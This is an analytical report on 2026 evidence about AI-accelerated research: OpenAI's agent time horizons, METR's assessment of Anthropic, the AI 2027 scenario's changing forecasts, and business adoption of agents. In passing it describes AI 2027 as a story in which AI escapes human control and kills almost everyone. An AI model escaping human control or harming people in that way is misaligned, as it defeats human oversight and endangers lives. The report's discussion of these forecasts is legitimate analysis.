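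Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for failures that no model could have avoided, which happen when a researcher sets an ambiguous or impossible task or an agent's tools are faulty. To his credit, the adjustment narrows the gap he is writing about, and he finds that the size of the adjustment makes little difference to his conclusions.

There is good reason to make some adjustment of this kind. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. The 80% horizon for all tasks would then be a 94% horizon for the possible ones, which is much shorter than their 80% horizon. METR's 80% horizons don't have this problem because people can do its tasks.

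OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If we place the two groups of tasks at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's type of curve through them, we get these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The October figure for the 80% horizon matches Naam's, though this calculation doesn't adjust for impossible tasks. The match is partly luck, because the figure depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes, still far below the benchmark estimate.

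The rough calculation supports Naam's claim that the gap is growing at 80% reliability, but offers little support for it at 50%. A doubling time of five months is only slightly longer than the four months or so that recent studies found for METR's horizons. Agents became much better at completing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. People who need dependable work would agree with Naam, but researchers who can check results and discard the bad ones benefit from the longer 50% horizon.

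Some of the 33-fold gap may arise because the two sides base their times on different workers. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who knew the software. If OpenAI's time estimates describe its own experienced researchers, adjusting for this difference would reduce the gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam acknowledges the problem, but he puts the difference at no more than tenfold and notes that the gaps are larger. The rest probably comes from the untidiness of real work. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

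### How agents that often fail can save time

An agent that fails at more than half of its long tasks can still be useful to a researcher, because when it fails she loses only the time she spent describing the task and checking the result.

Suppose a task would take her three hours, and describing and checking it takes 30 minutes. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. Her average time is then:

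30 + (1 − p) × 180 minutes

where p is the agent's chance of success. At March's success rate of 23%, this comes to about 169 minutes, so delegating saves her only 11 minutes. At October's rate of 46%, it comes to 127 minutes and saves her 53. The success rate doubled, but the time saved grew almost fivefold, because the cost of describing and checking stayed the same. This may help explain why use of agents grew so much faster than their success rates did. The agents at OpenAI did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May.

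Delegating saves time whenever describing and checking the task takes less time than p multiplied by the length of the task. At 46%, the limit for a three-hour task is 83 minutes. At 25%, the rate for code that runs finished models, it is 45 minutes, and such code probably takes longer to check. A failure can also do more harm than in this example. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An unnoticed mistake could spoil experiments that depend on the work.

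Agents can save more time than the formula suggests, because a researcher can do something else while the agents work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. A failed attempt may also produce a partial solution. TechRadar mentions experimental tools that used to take several days to test and now take one day.

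OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as much work as a full team without agents, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. The question was hypothetical, and staff may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues. But they had to weigh agents against something they valued, which should discourage wild answers.

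### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Forecasters care most about whether the models themselves improve faster, which success at tasks does not directly measure. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test results for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, the amount of computing power Anthropic used, and Anthropic's staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

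METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything from the public version, and it cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still describe its access and tell readers whether a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed.

The main published result uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, on this measure, the company made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. That range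 is wider than the statistical interval because it also allows for the index being misleading.

Part of the evidence comes from models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) explains that the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump when the Mythos model appeared and no lasting change of pace.

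METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% doesn't apply to the whole year.

### How METR weighed the claims of Anthropic's staff

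Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Among users of the company's best internal model, the average estimate was that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the average among users of Mythos 5 had been half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

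In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found its staff survey little help in judging the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own experiments with programmers give another reason for caution about such surveys. In early 2025, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later experiment with some of the same people, AI appeared to cut their time by 18%, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. METR (2026) warns that the true gain could be much higher, since the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

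Anthropic's code output is easier to measure than productivity, but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this implies for research output. In one common economic formula, if coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles the output, since the cube root of eight is two. If coding accounts for half, output rises about 2.8 times. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than double output in every standard model he considered.

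Kwa's calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold, and the same formula would give gains of 1.6 and 2. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no one else did.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Anthropic could have increased other inputs. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

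Their explanation and METR's overlap, because agents cost money too. If a company doubles its spending on experiments, and agents design and run the extra ones, both the money and the agents contribute to the results. Separating the two would require knowing what the company could have achieved by spending the same amount on people and chips without agents. Anthropic's unpublished data might contain clues, but outside economists cannot examine that data.

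Naam argues that Anthropic accelerated partly because it was behind, and catching up with rivals is easier than setting new records. METR concedes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than its measured pace in those years, it accelerated by a factor of about 1.6, not 1.9. The index could also exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

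Results from OpenAI suggest less acceleration. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured for the best models since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, so even this difference may not be real. It would probably be larger if AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at every leading company. OpenAI may have gained less from AI than Anthropic did, or its pace may already have risen before August 2025.

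The evidence that Anthropic's models improved faster on benchmarks is therefore fairly strong, but the case that AI caused most of the speedup depends on trusting METR. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. NDTV reports that METR's researchers disagreed about some of the findings. Zvi writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it seems unlikely that they found one because they were looking for it.

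Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and a company about to sell shares to the public has a strong interest in the first. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

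### What still slows research down

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole job gets done. Suppose agents make 60% of a researcher's work five times as fast and don't help with the other 40%. The job then takes 52% of the original time, so she works about 1.9 times as fast. Even if agents did their 60% instantly, she would work only 2.5 times as fast. For this reason, OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

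Agents have already removed some delays. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Staff say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

Computing power is harder to replace. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes chips and time however quickly an agent writes the code. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a great deal.

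An episode that month suggests that OpenAI's researchers wanted to run more experiments than their chips allowed. On 7 August the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after finding early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for experiments on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The episode also shows that restricting one model can speed up work on others, which is a weakness of deliberate restraint.

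METR saw no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. That doesn't contradict OpenAI, because a shortage can slow research without stopping it. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public report.

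The other main limit is judgement about what to try and which results to believe. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. Researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste", the sense of which ideas are promising, and produced poor work that people had to check closely before scaling it up. METR heard that AI at Anthropic mainly helped people do research and rarely made fully independent contributions.

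This division of labour shows signs of changing at OpenAI. The company asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining credited every idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited all the main ideas to people. One pretraining researcher thought he was better than the agents at choosing ideas, but had no confidence that this would last.

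## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' changing dates

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Five days later the AI Futures Project announced that AI would probably be able to run AI research without people in 2027, one to three years sooner than its members had predicted in August. This small group of forecasters is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story from April 2025 in which AI may escape human control. Its members have revised their dates in public ever since and explained most of the changes, so readers can follow one detailed forecast through each revision.

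### What the scenario predicted

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. He owes much of his reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he wrote in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the essay's technical predictions, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, held up, but that most of its predictions about politics and culture did not.

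*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents go on sale but are often unreliable |
| Early 2026 | With AI's help, OpenBrain makes a week and a half's algorithmic progress in a week |
| Mid-2026 | China's government merges the country's AI projects |
| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human programmers |
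| August 2027 | AI outperforms the best human AI researchers |
| End of 2027 | AI is far better than people at nearly all mental work |

The story then splits. In one ending AI kills almost everyone, and in the other the developers slow down and keep control.

The authors did not think these events were more likely than not to happen by 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander writes that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, but his median had already moved to 2028. The other authors' medians were later still, and Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author and superforecaster, says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

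The most likely year for an event can easily be earlier than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Writing a scenario one step at a time, with each step taking its most likely length, widens the gap. If each of five steps most likely takes four months but averages six because delays can be long, the scenario will last 20 months, while the average outcome is 30.

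The group's later forecasts use several milestones, which news reports often confuse.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work |

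The "superhuman coder" of the 2025 forecasts was similar to the automated coder but somewhat more capable.

### The curve behind the dates

The authors had almost finished the scenario when METR published its first time horizons, but their supporting forecast used METR's data. In one of the forecast's methods, they set the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need, assumed how fast horizons double, and then modeled faster progress as AI began to help with research. In some runs of the model, each doubling also took 10% less time than the one before.

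That last assumption makes a big difference. Suppose the 80% horizon is 15 minutes in spring 2025, a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years (about 20,000 hours), and the first doubling takes four and a half months. AI reaches that level after about 16 doublings, which is in spring 2031 if they all take equally long, but in spring 2028 if each is 10% shorter than the one before. With shrinking doubling times, even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5/0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028.

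In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of this curve. He argued that the authors had given little justification for its shape and that the starting horizon barely affected the result. In the example above, reducing the spring 2025 horizon from 15 minutes to 15 seconds would move the date by less than four months, compared with more than two years under a constant doubling time. He also objected that the curve did not fit the past. The example puts a two-second horizon in early 2017 when run backwards from a one-hour horizon in February 2025, but GPT-2 reached that level in 2019.

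Lifland accepted that the model contained mistakes, but defended the idea that doublings would get faster. He argued that a two-year project requires few skills that a one-year project doesn't, so later doublings should be easier. An AI that could do everything people do would also have no maximum task length, whereas with a constant doubling time the maximum would always be finite. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must steepen eventually, but it doesn't show that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, or that the steepening had begun by 2025.

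The authors' shorter doubling time had better support. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that, within weeks of the scenario's release, OpenAI's newest models fell on the faster curve they had predicted rather than on METR's seven-month doubling trend. This was evidence of how fast growth was, but it didn't show whether growth was accelerating.

### How the dates moved

These are the authors' medians. The first two rows mix milestones, because the authors had not yet settled on common ones.

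| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – | – |
| November 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | About 2030 | – | – | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | A new model with less help from AI at first |
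| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Faster growth in time horizons |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | New ways to estimate the date |
| 16 August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – | – |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The group replaced its forecasting model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reviews older ways of predicting AGI, then describes the new model, which simulates how computing power and research labour produce better AI models. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese commentary, gives the new model's typical dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. He stresses the limits on electricity, data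 centres and chips, but the group attributes most of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward again, giving four reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to METR's larger set of tasks, added newly tested models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

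The first three reasons came from data and the fourth from a change of opinion. The record 80% horizon was then about an hour and a half, 12 doublings short of the three working years previously required. At a constant 5.5 months per doubling, reaching that level would take 66 months. A doubling time of four months reduces this to 48 months, and lowering the requirement to one working year reduces it to about 42. In this rough calculation, the faster measured trend accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction. The full model produces earlier dates and smaller changes.

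In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods that didn't use time horizons. One extrapolated AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolated uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the uplift had been 1.2, the top of METR's estimate for programmers outside these companies, the same method would have given May 2029.

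The five-month figure is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The two results are hard to compare because the first is the median answer from 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second is an average from a different survey. Kokotajlo partly allowed for this by choosing a longer doubling time than the surveys implied.

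The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before he chose his inputs.

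### How the authors graded themselves

In autumn 2025 an outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that every prediction for August had come true by the end of September. The scenario's first five months had therefore taken six, about 83% of the predicted pace, although the assessment's author notes that these were the easiest predictions to check.

The authors assess the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace of the story. At a pace of 75%, events that take 12 months in the story take 16 in reality. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace at about 65%. By August the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to 70–90%, and calculated that a pace of 75% would lead to an automated coder in mid-2027.

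An overall pace depends on which measures it includes. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the authors had predicted in the 65% assessment. The benchmarks and data centres were much closer to the scenario, but they are weaker evidence of what AI can do at work. Revenue was at 80%, and one of the authors replied that it had since passed the prediction. If four measures stood at 17%, 80%, 90% and 100%, their mean would be 72% and their median 85%, and leaving out the lowest would raise the mean to 90%.

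The August assessment also dropped some old predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% isn't an exact measure of how much progress sped up. Uplift scored poorly partly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had helped at the start of the scenario. The scenario did far worse on the length of real tasks. Its 80% horizon is more than 100 times the one Naam calculates from OpenAI's and Google's internal work.

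The authors considered their chapter on the automation of coding in early 2026 very accurate. The gap between American and Chinese models was seven months, close to the six they had predicted. They also acknowledged other errors. They had predicted that China would merge its AI projects but found no sign of it, and they had overestimated how well companies would protect themselves against hackers. Their largest error was predicting that AI would become more prominent in the public mind, since the survey they had chosen showed no increase.

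### Why METR's estimate was a surprise

METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

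The probability was low because overall progress speeds up much less than coding does. On Kokotajlo's August estimates, coding uplift would have reached about 2.5 by November. Under the formula that Kwa used for Anthropic's code, if coding accounts for half of research output, output rises by the square root of 2.5, to about 1.6 times its old level. If better methods account for half of the improvement in models and more computing power for the rest, overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require 2.4 times the research output and nearly six times the coding speed. The group's model is more complicated, but it includes the same kinds of bottleneck.

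The comparison with *AI 2027* also changed. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the authors re-created the scenario's path with their current model and found that it reached a speed-up of 1.7 in about April 2027. Real progress therefore appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. At the start of the year, however, AI's help with research had been the measure furthest behind it. Either AI's contribution grew enormously in a few months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

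With their own model in doubt, the authors tried several substitutes.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
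| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method gives two dates because one version allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Davidson's model applies only if AI can keep improving itself through software alone, without more chips. Only Davidson's model and the last method in the table allow for AI speeding up its own development further, so the authors consider some of the other methods' dates conservative. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the date extrapolated from their answers too early.

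The February date needs the most caution. Fewer than 4% of runs in Kokotajlo's version had a speed-up of 1.7, so a set of 10,000 runs would leave fewer than 400. In a typical surviving run, AI's research judgement already matched the median human researcher's in September 2026. These runs show what would follow if the model's structure were right and its inputs unusual. They are less informative if the structure is wrong, and the authors reached no firm conclusion about why their model had failed. Their dates also became later when they required runs to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November.

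The authors judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive at some point in 2027, rather than simply adopting the February date. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

### How much one report can support

All three authors moved their medians into 2027 mainly because of one report on one company, which had removed much of the evidence from it. Readers can see the curve behind the 1.9-fold acceleration, but as 凤凰网 notes, there is much less public evidence for AI's 80% share, and therefore for the 1.7-fold speed-up attributed to AI. The curve is also uncertain, because the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold when METR tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, its own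 contribution would range from a 1.08-fold speed-up, which would have surprised almost no one, to a 2.5-fold speed-up.

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but he withdrew much of that support on 22 November. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments than its past trend implied. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli cites a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling experimental computing power speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

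He also thinks the staff's claims that AI speeds them up greatly are implausible. On his assumptions, if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. OpenAI's staff said they would give up 40% of their team to keep using AI, and he calculates from this that AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast. The same answer would mean that each person with AI does the work of 1.7 people, but the speed-up is smaller because, in his model, making everyone twice as fast helps much more than hiring twice as many people. If each researcher were 1.3 times as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.1 times as fast.

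This is a useful check, but it probably understates AI's effect. Tadepalli says that OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, and that OpenAI may have gained less than Anthropic. His two explanations, factors of 1.24 and 1.1, also multiply to less than 1.4, far below METR's figure of 1.9. He expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than the survey implies, and Anthropic may have more than doubled its computing power for experiments. If these don't close the gap, the benchmark curve must exaggerate the acceleration.

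Google's recovery is weaker evidence for his view. He argues that if AI's help with research decided who led the field, DeepMind should not have caught up through Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, since its internal models seemed to be behind. But he concedes that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models, which are the ones used for research.

His strongest objection is to the last step of the forecast, in which an AI that is superhuman at research soon masters every other kind of mental work. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether this step would follow. Many sceptics expect the step to be slow because other fields lack data or clear measures of success. METR's report may well change their estimate of when the step begins, but it should not change their minds about how long it will take.

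### Who else moved

Several other forecasters changed their views that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also asked for far more and better evidence. Mother Jones notes that even most people who worry about such risks think the worst are years away. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* says that Dwarkesh Patel also revised his expectations.

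Their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they read the same report, Cotra works for the organisation that wrote it, and she and Christiano are married. Some critics also question how well METR can check Anthropic when it depends on the company for access. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said the public version was "missing too much".

Zvi changed his forecast only slightly. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people who made large changes in November had ignored earlier evidence. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only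 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

That criticism is partly fair. The benchmark acceleration was public, and the AI Futures Project could have given it more weight in August and September. METR added an outsider's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, which nobody could have inferred from the curve alone.

### Responsive forecasters, flexible model

Large revisions are common in this field. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Moving a date by a year or two after new measurements looks reasonable by comparison. The AI Futures Project's members also moved their dates later in 2025, even though admitting that progress was slower made the title "AI 2027" look wrong. They have campaigned to slow AI development, so early dates suit their cause, but that motive can't explain the 2025 revisions.

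The authors moved their dates in the same direction three times during 2026, which is too few times to show that they learn slowly. The size of the last change is more troubling. In August they said they felt somewhat more confident because their methods agreed, but within three months Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher by about three years in response to a single report.

The three authors' August forecasts differed widely even though all three used the model. Their medians for an automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so very few outcomes could have counted much against his forecast. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, which makes his forecast much easier to prove wrong. Forecasters without a formal model can change their estimates just as readily. In a discussion of *Q1 2026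 Timelines Update*, one first placed his dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his numbers and decided that he was close to Lifland.

The model made a fairly definite prediction about the near future, which seems to have failed: it gave METR's result less than a 4% chance. Its predictions about more distant milestones depended largely on each author's choice of inputs. When asked in an online discussion whether another year of data should narrow the uncertainty, one member of the AI Futures Project said that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily widen if progress seemed slower.

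Judging the November forecast may be difficult because it depends on whether a company would rather keep its AI or its best researchers, a choice it is unlikely to face. The group also decided in August that its forecasts would apply only if progress went as fast as technically possible. Anthropic has since delayed the early training of its next model, so if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the group could say that its condition was not met. The speed-up is easier to check. Half of the runs that match METR's estimate reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, which would require AI's help with research to grow very quickly over the winter.

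## AI agents in ordinary companies, 2025 and 2026

Most firms lack the AI companies' early access to models and experience with them, but in early 2025 many people in the industry expected agents to spread through ordinary offices within the year. In January, Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. In October, Karpathy told Patel that the "year of agents" was more likely to be a decade.

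Their disagreement was partly about the meaning of "agent". Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern to whom a manager could hand over work. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, and he had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents when he came across Karpathy's remark. Agents that fit Willison's definition did spread that year, mostly among programmers, but companies still don't have the kind Karpathy described.

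### How many companies use AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Companies have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share that had recently used AI in their business rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. The survey share gives a bakery with four employees the same weight as a bank, so it is a poor guide to how many people work for firms that use AI.

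Large companies are further along. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than either survey would suggest. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September, for a total of about $135 billion. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compares such revenue with the wages of the world's knowledge workers, which he puts at tens of trillions of dollars. Even if those wages came to only $10 trillion, the two companies' combined revenue would be a little over 1% of that. This suggests that AI is doing a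 small part of firms' work, even though they are buying a great deal of it.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, denies that stodgy managers are the reason the largest American companies have been slow to adopt AI. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. Models should be good at these tasks, which are short and involve only language, but he rated the results five out of ten and still hires people for the work.

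Patel thinks employees are useful less for their intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements as they practise. Models do not improve in this way. A model may pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. A user can write longer instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, so that no student learns to play. Companies can therefore hand over separate tasks but not whole jobs, and if AI stopped improving, he wrote, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

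Models forget because they store knowledge in their parameters, which training adjusts and the developer then freezes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem that researchers first saw more than 35 years ago and call catastrophic forgetting. Language models have no equivalent of the human hippocampus, which stores new memories separately while the rest of the brain gradually absorbs them.

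A model might be able to learn a job by keeping all its experience of that job in its context, the text it can consult while it works. Patel considers this possibility in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, which is about 1,000 working hours. An employee who reads and hears 100 words a minute for that long takes in six million words, or about 7.5 million tokens. Some models could already accept a million tokens in 2025, so the gap is not enormous. The bigger difficulty is that models tend to perform worse with very long contexts. Patel also objects that whatever a model learns this way stays in one user's context and never improves the model itself.

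Anthropic's leaders were more hopeful. Amodei said in August 2025 that learning on the job might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises a February 2026 interview in which Amodei argued that learning within a context falls between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

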